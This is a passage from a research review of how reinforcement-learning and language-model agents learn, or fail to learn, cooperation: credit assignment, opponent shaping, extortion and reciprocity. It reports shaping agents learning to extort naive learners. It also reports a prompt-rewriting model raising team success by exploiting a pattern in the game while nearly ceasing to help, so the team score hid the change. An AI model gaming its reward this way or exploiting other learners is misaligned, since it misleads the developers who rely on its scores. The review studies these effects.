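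The results of a related task in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) are harder to interpret. Four agents live in areas with different berries, and each agent's reward rises steeply with the number of different types it holds at the end. They could all gain by leaving berries for each other, but over 7,000 episodes they learned to hoard and almost stopped dropping berries. Each agent's reward depends only on its own collection, so they may have lacked an incentive to share as well as a way to discover the benefit.

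Willis and colleagues found that agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when cooperation is in their own interest. In their third game, five agents eat mushrooms, and each mushroom eaten makes more of its kind grow. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, while green ones reward everybody. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because it also gets a reward when the others later eat the extra green mushrooms. Agents that started with all five players present almost always ate red ones. Agents learned to prefer green only when the researchers added players one at a time, which made the benefit of a green mushroom larger at first.

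### Why a shared reward gets noisier

In a long line, a team reward makes it hard to see what any one agent contributed. Suppose n agents each cooperate half the time, with b = 1 and c = 1/2, and each receives the team's total. Any agent except the last raises the total by 1/2 when it cooperates. The others' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/4, and the agent has to detect the difference of 1/2 against this variation to learn that cooperating is better.

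Suppose it compares the average total after cooperating with the average after defecting. The table shows how many episodes it needs before the expected difference is twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

| Agents in the line | Standard deviation due to the others | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 196 |

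With a team reward, an agent needs 4(n − 1) episodes, so the number grows in proportion to the number of other agents. If it receives only its own reward plus its successor's, it needs about 20 episodes however long the line is. Subtracting the benefit it inherited reduces this to 4. In a long line, a reward limited to the agent and its successor is therefore easier to learn from than a team reward, but it leaves out any benefit to later agents.

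This example is consistent with the general theory. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of an agent's learning signal into a part from its own exploration and a part from the other agents. The second part grows with the number of other agents. *Critical-State RL* (2026) shows that when K decisions share one reward, the learning signal for each decision is still correct on average, but its signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√K, so training needs about K times as many samples.

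Noise can also reinforce defection. In the ten-agent example, the average total is 2. If agent 5 defects, the total is still above 2 about a quarter of the time, because enough of the others happened to cooperate. When that happens, an algorithm that strengthens actions followed by above-average totals makes agent 5 more likely to defect. With only two agents in the line, this never happens to the first agent.

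These errors cancel out over enough episodes, but an agent that has become idle, which researchers call "lazy", has little reason to start contributing again. If all ten agents cooperate, the total is 4. If agent 5 defects, the total falls to 3.5, but agent 5 still receives the same reward as the agents that cooperated. Idleness can also help the team, though. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than a single trained agent, so they would all have earned more if six of them had stayed idle.

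One remedy is to estimate each agent's contribution. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested an estimate based on removing an agent from a team of language-model agents. The estimate had 0.41 times the noise of a shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. Reducing the noise didn't improve training with three agents. With nine, agents trained by a method that compares identical copies within a team learned faster than agents trained on a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

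Another method is to return to a recorded decision, try alternatives and run several continuations from there. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) reports that the noise in the credit estimates then depends on how many continuations each decision gets and how much their results vary, not on the number of agents. The credit can still be unreliable if the choices make little difference to the result. When the researchers split the continuations in half and compared the two estimates, the reliability was 0.64 for a chain of two agents but only 0.16 for three.

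Each of those continuations also needs a new evaluation of the result, which can take a lot of resources. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses fewer resources, for agents that act in a fixed order and share one reward. It uses past episodes to fit the team's reward as a sum of contributions, one from each agent's action. It then samples how later agents would respond to an alternative action and credits the earlier agent with the change. In the cost-and-benefit model, the fitted contribution of a cooperative act would be b − c, and the sampled responses would show whether it led successors to cooperate too.

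Deshmukh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated teams for which they could calculate the correct credit exactly. With 16 agents, the credit it assigned had about one-thirtieth the mean squared error of shared reward. The gain in learning was smaller and depended on the number of agents in the sequence. With two, agents learned slightly better with shared reward, while with ten, the new method's shortfall from the best possible reward was 18% smaller than shared reward's. Counting an agent's effects on its successors helped only when the successors depended strongly on what came before; otherwise, leaving those effects out worked as well or slightly better.

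The researchers also trained teams of four small language models to answer science questions in turn, with each model seeing the earlier answers. When the reward required the models to agree on the correct answer, the team's final reward was 0.91 with the new method and 0.84 with shared reward. When the reward depended on how many models were individually correct, shared reward finished slightly ahead (0.92 against 0.90), but the difference was within the margin of error.

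A second team, made up of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, wrote programs and earned a reward only for the finished program. Individual credit reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, or by 24% without the one task that produced most of the gain. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so better credit mainly helped some teams get there sooner.

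## Agents that influence how later agents learn

An agent with no built-in stake in its successor may still have a reason to help if its behaviour changes what another agent learns and the two meet again. A learner adjusts its policy to its rewards, some of which depend on how its partner treats it, so the partner can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting. Once the learner has adjusted, it helps more often, and the partner receives b each time. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" is often worth cooperating with.

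Suppose an agent meets a learner L times and pays c at every meeting, and the learner starts to cooperate after the first k. The agent's total reward is (L − k)b − Lc, which is better than the 0 from mutual defection when

(L − k)/L > c/b

An agent that helps in every meeting gains from teaching a learner to help back only if the share of meetings after the learner changes exceeds c/b, where b is what an agent gains from being helped and c is what it loses by helping. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, teaching is worthwhile if the learner changes after 40 of 100 meetings, but not if it changes after 60. An agent that helps only in return for help loses less before the learner changes, so it can gain from teaching a slower learner.

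Ordinary algorithms treat the partner's current policy as a fixed part of the environment. An agent trained with them misses the opportunity to influence how its partner learns, because its updates do not account for the effect of its own behaviour on the partner's later policy. Researchers call such an agent a naive learner.

### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early shaping method known as LOLA. Later methods have overtaken it, but its formula makes clear what shaping requires. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive agent 1 follows the slope of V₁ in its own parameters, ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent expects its partner to take one naive learning step, η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the step, and maximises its own return after that step. To a first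 approximation, it moves in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The second term is the effect of shaping. ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1's return depends on its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which its partner learns. If either is 0, the term is 0.

Agent 1 can't shape its partner's learning by helping unconditionally, because the partner still saves c by defecting no matter how much agent 1 has helped. Agent 1 has to make its help depend on what its partner does.

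A game with two moves shows the difference. Agent 2 first cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 then repays cooperation with probability r and never repays defection, so

V₁ = q(b − rc)  and  V₂ = q(rb − c)

Agent 2 learns to cooperate only if r > c/b. Repaying lowers agent 1's payoff by qc, so a naive agent 1 learns to stop, and agent 2 then learns to defect. For a LOLA agent, the slope in r is −qc + ηb(b − rc). With b = 1, c = 1/2, q = 1/2 and r = 0, this is η − 1/4, so the agent starts to repay if it expects agent 2's learning step η to be larger than 1/4.

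Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, subtracting 2 from every reward so that mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat. But they knew each other's parameters exactly, which real agents rarely would. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins for 1 point each, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

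LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

### One long episode made of many short ones

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found an example of this in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each scores −100 if they crash. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86 because each agent kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

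Their own method, M-FOS, is also part of the field's history by now, but later work still uses its central idea. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long episode. Each step of this long episode is a complete episode of the ordinary game, after which the partner updates its policy and the shaping agent chooses its next one. The shaper's objective is the sum of its returns over all of these ordinary episodes:

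J = R₁(φ₁, ψ₁) + R₁(φ₂, ψ₂) + … + R₁(φ_T, ψ_T)

Here φₜ is the shaper's policy in ordinary episode t, ψₜ is its partner's, and T was 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. The partner then restarts from a new random policy. Because the partner's learning is now part of the environment, a standard algorithm can train the shaper without a formula for the partner's updates.

The average scores per round, on the same scale as LOLA's, were as follows:

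| First agent and second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, the shaper played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating. It then alternated between rewarding cooperation a little and simply defecting, and the partner updated too slowly to keep up. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2.

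M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm. When they used a policy-gradient method, both agents scored about −1.03. To get two shapers to cooperate, they had to train them against naive learners first and gradually replace those learners with other shapers, because the result of training shapers together from the start depends heavily on their initial policies.

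### How extortion can lead to cooperation

The shaper's treatment of naive learners resembles extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gain. With b = 2 and c = 1, suppose it cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 per round, and one that always defects gets 0. A learner that is patient enough will therefore cooperate, and the extortioner will get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 per round.

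Two extortioners do badly if neither changes, because each often fails to repay the other. But since 60% is more than c/b = 1/2, each gives the other a reason to cooperate. Both can therefore become more cooperative if they keep learning.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they began by always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained together, they became cooperative. Groups containing both naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate. Naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because its members could not observe anyone learning from one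 episode to the next.

The same explanation accounts for why LOLA agents that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, while those that looked many updates ahead got low rewards. Over a few updates, the partner an agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner's learning. Over many updates, the imagined partner turns into an ordinary naive learner, so both agents try to extort each other. In a test of this explanation, a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead extorted a new naive learner.

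### Learning within a single game

These experiments needed some agents to update quickly and others slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a Google team removed that division. Their agents were small recurrent networks, which can remember the whole game so far. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed agent that remembered only the previous round and had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learning agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced. The games lasted 100 rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1.

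The team tried two algorithms, one of which was A2C, a standard actor-critic method. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts probability towards the action with the higher predicted reward. The network first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed agents, then in 30 phases that each added 20,000 new games. With both algorithms, learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

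To find out why, the team reproduced the process in stages. They first trained agents only against the random fixed opponents. These agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy in the early rounds, then switch to the best reply. Their weights stayed fixed during a game, so they adapted only through what they remembered of it, which is called in-context learning.

The team then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned extortion. A frozen agent is vulnerable because it still adjusts its moves to the rewards within the game, so it starts cooperating once its opponent makes cooperation slightly more rewarding. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C agent's irregular play suggests that it had found weaknesses specific to this opponent, so its higher score may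 not come from extortion alone.

In the next stage, two extortioners trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other during a game, and the weight updates between games reinforced this. The PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting, which the team attributes to unstable training.

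The full training mix combines these stages. Agents have to keep adapting because they regularly meet unfamiliar fixed opponents, and this adaptability lets other learning agents influence them. Two further tests support the explanation:

| Training condition | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identity revealed | Defection |
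| Learning agents only | Defection |

In the second condition, the agent saw either a fixed opponent's exact probabilities or a signal that it was facing another learner, so it could choose its reply at the start and did not need to adapt. By contrast, agents that cooperate on the basis of similarity need information about a partner's policy to cooperate. The third condition is a cleaner test for A2C than for PPI, because the team also replaced PPI's initial training games with random moves.

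The result comes from one two-player game. The team assumed that their small networks would treat 100 rounds much like a game without a fixed end. A larger model might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one, then in progressively earlier ones.

Better inference about a partner may also do little if the agent has no reason to use it to cooperate. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) tested agents of a different design that give some weight to their partner's welfare. Learning about the partner raised cooperation modestly, but when the weight was at least 0.5, agents cooperated almost all the time with or without that learning.

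Another recent approach trains the learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, built a network that computes how to change an agent's policy after each match from the agent's own experience. They trained this rule to maximise reward over lifetimes of 100 matches, mostly against naive learners and copies of itself. The rule had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, although some rival methods had access to their opponents' policies or parameters. Its cooperation with copies is weaker evidence of shaping, because training gave each copy the average of their two rewards, so each benefited directly from the other's success.

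### An internal reward for reciprocity

Shaping over many episodes takes a lot of training. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) instead gave agents called Reciprocators an immediate reward for responding in kind to good or bad treatment. The method first measures each action's influence, which is the other agent's expected return after that action minus its expected return under the acting agent's usual behaviour. In the cost-and-benefit model, ignoring later rounds, an agent that usually cooperates with probability p has an influence of b(1 − p) when it cooperates and −bp when it defects.

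The Reciprocator keeps a running balance B, adding its partner's influence on it and subtracting its own influence on its partner. Its internal reward at each step is

B × (the Reciprocator's influence on its partner)

with B taken from the previous step. A positive balance rewards it for helping and a negative one for harming. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the internal reward by Bb and lowers the ordinary reward by c. If the two rewards have equal weight and later effects don't matter, the Reciprocator should cooperate when

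B > c/b

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the same prisoner's dilemma as LOLA and M-FOS. Against a naive learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and its partner −1.06, both almost as good as under full cooperation. Against M-FOS, it scored −1.06 to M-FOS's −0.98, a much smaller loss than naive learners had. In a version of the Coin Game, pairs of Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

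The results with naive partners are better evidence of shaping than the results between two Reciprocators, because the designer gave both Reciprocators an internal reward for reciprocity but gave the naive partners none. Reciprocators need to observe the other agent's actions and rewards, and the designer has to choose how much the internal reward counts.

In games played round by round, cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell. As the partner cooperated more reliably, p approached 1 and its influence b(1 − p) approached 0. The Reciprocator then received little internal reward for helping, so it began to defect. The partner responded by defecting more, which made its own behaviour less predictable and restored the reward for reciprocity.

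### Defecting first and cooperating with partners who stay

Agents can also encourage cooperation by choosing which partners to keep. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, studied 20 Q-learners that played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds per episode. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0. After each round, either player could end the partnership, in which case both joined a pool to be rematched at random. Agents knew nothing about a new partner's past. They learned one policy for the first round of a partnership and another, based on the partner's last move, for later rounds.

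Within 100 episodes, most agents had learned to defect against new partners. They gradually learned to leave partners who defected in later rounds, which made it safer to cooperate with those who remained. After 5 million episodes, both agents cooperated in about 75% of rounds. A typical agent defected in the first round, stayed with its partner anyway, and then either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. When Russell and colleagues replaced partner choice with random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect.

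The initial defection reduces what an agent gains by exploiting a partner and moving on, but not enough by itself to make staying and cooperating pay more. Two agents that defect once and then cooperate each earn 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 per episode. An agent that could keep finding partners willing to cooperate in the second round, exploit them and leave would earn 1 + 5 every two rounds, or 60 per episode. In the simulated population, however, cooperators tended to stay together, so an agent looking for a new partner was likely to meet another defector.

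Letting agents learn a separate policy for the second round lowered mutual cooperation to about 60%. Most agents defected in the first two rounds and began cooperating in the third, so each new partnership took longer to become worthwhile.

### When the change comes back to the agent that caused it

An agent in a one-way chain may influence what its successor learns, for example by leaving conditions in which cooperation is more rewarding, but it gains no reward from doing so. Its own reward is b·aₜ₋₁ − c·aₜ, which doesn't depend on the successor's policy. In LOLA's formula, ∇₂V₁ is therefore 0, so the shaping term disappears and only the incentive to avoid losing c remains. Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because the successor's later behaviour never affects the agent. The dominance proof therefore applies to teaching a successor as well as to helping it.

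If agent t had a stake in its successors, the factor would be non-zero. But if that stake covered only the next agent's reward, agent t would have a reason to teach that agent to defect and save c. Agent t would have a reason to teach cooperation only if its stake also covered enough of the benefit to later agents.

Without such a stake, shaping needs a return path, meaning that the later agent's changed behaviour has to affect the reward of the agent that caused the change. Whether this happens depends on the training schedule:

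| Schedule | Is there a return path? |
|---|---|
| A long-lived agent trains with a series of fresh learners, over many episodes with each | Yes, while each learner remains its partner |
| Two learners train side by side and keep meeting | Yes, but naive learners ignore it |
| Agents with fixed weights adapt to each other in a long game | Yes, later in the same game |
| An old agent overlaps with its successor | Yes, if the successor changes before the old agent leaves |
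| Agents form a ring, so the last affects the first | Yes, but the effect may fade on the way round |
| Each agent stops training and leaves before the next starts | No |

In M-FOS, the shaper meets one learner after another, but spends 100 episodes with each and can benefit from the changes it causes in that learner. Training must also credit the shaper for that benefit. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes a version of M-FOS in which the shaper updates its policy only at the end of a trial of many episodes, using the rewards from all of them. If it used each episode's reward separately, changes in the learner's policy would still affect the shaper's later rewards, but the shaper would get no credit for the earlier episodes in which it caused those changes.

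An agent can also shape others after its own training has ended. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, which optimises a fixed policy to influence learners. In a line of agents, a frozen predecessor can therefore still shape its successor, provided that the two remain in contact and the predecessor's training rewarded it for the results of such contact.

When agents overlap, L in the condition (L − k)/L > c/b is the number of episodes they share. If a successor needs 40 episodes to learn to cooperate and c/b = 1/2, a predecessor that helps throughout has to share more than 80 episodes with it. In a ring of n agents, suppose that receiving help raises each agent's probability of helping the next one by m. The first agent's help then increases the probability that the last agent helps the first by mⁿ⁻¹, and this increase has to exceed c/b for the first agent to gain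 from helping. With m = 0.9 and c/b = 1/2, the ring can have at most seven agents.

A designer who wants agents to ignore their successors can use the last schedule in the table, which removes the incentive to shape them. The designer of a long-lived system also has to check whether agents are learning to cooperate or to extort, because the same return path can reward either. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could shape recommendation systems, trading models and any other system that trains on real-world data. Many of those systems may be naive learners, the kind of partner that M-FOS exploited.

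## Generations of agents and language models

An agent can affect later agents after its own turn ends. If a developer starts a successor from its predecessor's weights, the successor begins with the predecessor's habits. A language model can pass on a strategy in words or a file of notes. A predecessor can also leave a changed environment, as the groups in the Intergenerational Goods Game did. Inheritance lets a habit of helping or defecting outlast the agent that learned it, but it gives that agent no reason to sacrifice c.

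### Learning by watching a predecessor

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained reinforcement learners that improved on their predecessors by watching them. Each new agent started from random weights, in a copy of the environment that also contained the best agent of the previous generation, which no longer learned. The new agent could always see the older one at the start of training but never by the end, so it had to learn to act without it. In one task, agents predicted the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining 1 for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one. After one round of learning from a predecessor, they scored higher than an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations.

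In one variant, all generations used the same weights and differed only in the contents of their networks' memory. The researchers first trained those weights alongside a demonstrator that knew the answers but made some errors. On the digit task, later generations learned less if the demonstrator had been very accurate or very random. Agents trained with a very accurate demonstrator relied on copying and explored too little, while those trained with a very random one didn't learn to make use of other agents.

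These experiments demonstrate transmission but contain no dilemma. A predecessor showed its successor how to do the task simply by doing it well, so c was 0. Each agent maximised its own reward, and Cook and colleagues left cooperative rewards to later work.

What agents inherit can also make them less cooperative. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) put language models through a series of games and found that the order mattered. When the series began with games whose equilibrium is defection, the models showed what the paper calls "learned pessimism": they carried lessons from short games into games where cooperation was viable.

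### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined inheritance with a game in which agents help others by giving up their own resources. Twelve agents, all running the same language model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, half of them acted as donors and chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount, so c/b is 1/2. If everyone always gave everything, the average holding would reach 30,720 units, and if nobody gave, it would stay at 10. The language models used are now obsolete, but later experiments still build on the design.

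No two agents met twice, so an agent that gave could receive help in return only from others who knew its reputation. A donor saw what its partner had last given and to whom, what that recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

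Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly and unreliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial cooperation, but five runs are too few to determine that level.

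The results depended more on what donors could see than on the donation multiplier. Multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 did not change the ranking of the models. Showing donors only their partner's last donation weakened cooperation among Claude agents and removed the gains among Gemini agents. This fits the standing rule for overlapping generations, which requires donors to distinguish an agent that refused a defector from one that refused a cooperator. Letting agents spend resources to punish others helped Claude agents somewhat, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

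Because selection in this game ranks individuals, generous agents survive only if others reward them enough. In the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that cooperation rose partly because Claude tends to rewrite any strategy in a more generous form.

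*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the control needed to detect such a bias. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, did arithmetic. Agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In the control group, there were no payments and agents left at random. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant with ten runs but is large enough to make the control worthwhile.

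The agents in this market didn't know how it paid them and received no feedback, so none of them could have planned the change. Selection caused it. In the market that charged for tokens, selection also removed accuracy, which the market did not price. Helping a successor usually takes extra tokens too, so a market that charged for them and ignored the benefit might select against helpful agents, although the experiment did not include any helping.

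Inherited cooperation may be easier to sustain when the same agents meet repeatedly. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation lasted through 100 generations of GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. The stability of this cooperation depended heavily on the shape of the network. GPT-4o agents drifted towards defection in the donor game, where no pair met more than once.

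### What prompted models do

In most experiments with language models, researchers describe a game in a prompt and record the model's answers. The payoffs don't change the model's weights, so these experiments measure how earlier training and the prompt's wording affect the answers. They can't show what reinforcement learning in the same game would produce.

Recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning, according to Tewolde's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. The evidence comes from *CoopEval* (2026), in which six models made more than 50,000 decisions while playing one another. The researchers then added ways for agents to influence each other's incentives. The scores below cover four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from general defection and 1 is the payoff from cooperation. For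 the last column, models that earned more became more common in the population.

| What the researchers added | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The first row is closest to a one-way chain. GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated there, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. Reputation worked less well. The score was 0.321 when agents saw a partner's own record and 0.227 when they also saw the records of its former partners. Tewolde suggests that the longer histories were hard to interpret. But more history helped in Vallinder and Hughes's game, so the value of history seems to depend on the model and how the prompt presents it.

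In another experiment Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was more like them. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from meaningful tests or random ones, and models tended to overestimate how much they resembled others. A developer who expects copies to cooperate because they choose alike would have to check that the models judge their similarity accurately.

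Other prompted models contribute when they have nothing to gain. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A group that contributes exactly 120 units keeps the other 120, while a group that contributes nothing keeps 240(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p exceeds 1/2.

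Four of the five models paid about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Most of them did so even at zero risk (p = 0), when payments protect nobody. The table shows the average amount paid at p = 0 under three prompts. The original prompt describes a climate account and tells players that the group must reach the target. The last prompt says that a player should care only about its own cash.

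| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Strong aversion to risk could explain equal payments at every positive p, but not payments at p = 0. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the pattern well either. In separate questions, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, yet they still paid the same amount. Even with the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues conclude that cooperation between copies of a model is not evidence that the model adapts to incentives.

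The contrast with the single-shot dilemmas is probably due in part to wording, since stating a selfish goal removed most of the payments at zero risk. Behavior also depends on the model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in another dilemma split into egoistic and altruistic types, and that this division persisted across changes to the prompt.

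Such habits may not last if developers or users keep the agents that earn most. Within a group that shares one pool, agents that contribute less end up with more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of only six agents, it favoured the model that contributed least. At p = 0.9, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was drawn at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share. Agents there also competed with members of other groups, so ruining their own group put them at a disadvantage. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved into defection under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection. An outer loop had the same effect on the evolved reward networks in the apple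 games.

### Paying to warn the next agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models respond to a stake in their successor's success. The agents form a ring. Each can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or pay k to find out which option is unsafe for the next agent and post a warning. Helping therefore costs c = 0.35 + k. In a version with two agents, scripted partners ensured that helping led to team success, which was worth b = 1 in total. The model received a share α of that amount, so helping paid when

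α > 0.35 + k

The condition for helping is that the stake must exceed c/b. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping at shares close to the predicted ones, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 across nine values of k. Sol never helped when helping would lose it 0.05, and always helped when helping would gain it 0.05.

Claude Fable 5's share hardly affected how often it helped. It helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus helped in 46.3% of such decisions, but in only 14.8% of those where its share was just below the threshold, so it must have helped more often when its share was even smaller. In their written reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the next agent safe.

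Fable's high rate of sacrifice did not carry over to a version with no scripted partners. There it made the sacrifice to get the information 55.6% of the time when k was 0, 5.6% when k was 0.15, and never when k was 0.40. This may be because its help no longer guaranteed success.

Team success can also rise without agents becoming more helpful. Malenfant had models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts to improve the game score. Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22.2% to 100% team success, while the share of decisions in which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the most attractive option was always unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to 0% when he reversed it. A developer who looked only at the team's score would have wrongly concluded that the agents were still cooperating.

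### What reinforcement learning does to cooperative models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the weights of several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three repeated two-player games. When each agent learned from its own reward, all the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated at first. The same tendency appeared in single-round games in the Kimi K2.6 experiment.

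In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages, propose how many coins to take, and see each other's hands and proposals before the next round. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins. If the player with the low value instead asks for none, that player gives up 5 and the other gains 50, so c/b is only 0.1. The other player could return the favour whenever the hands changed, but agents trained on their own reward still learned to ask for everything.

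Training on the sum of both rewards produced generous agents, which others could easily exploit. Piche and colleagues' preferred method, Advantage Alignment, makes agents reciprocate. An agent's advantage at a given step, A₁, measures how much better it did than expected. The method replaces A₁ with

A₁ + βγS·A₂

where A₂ is the partner's advantage at the same step, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has been doing well, S is positive and training strengthens actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training weakens them. In the cost-and-benefit model, ignoring later effects, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the first term by c and raises A₂ by b. Training therefore favours cooperation when βγS > c/b. S has much the same function as the running balance of good and bad treatment that the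 Reciprocators keep.

The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Training method | With a copy | Against an own-reward agent | That opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
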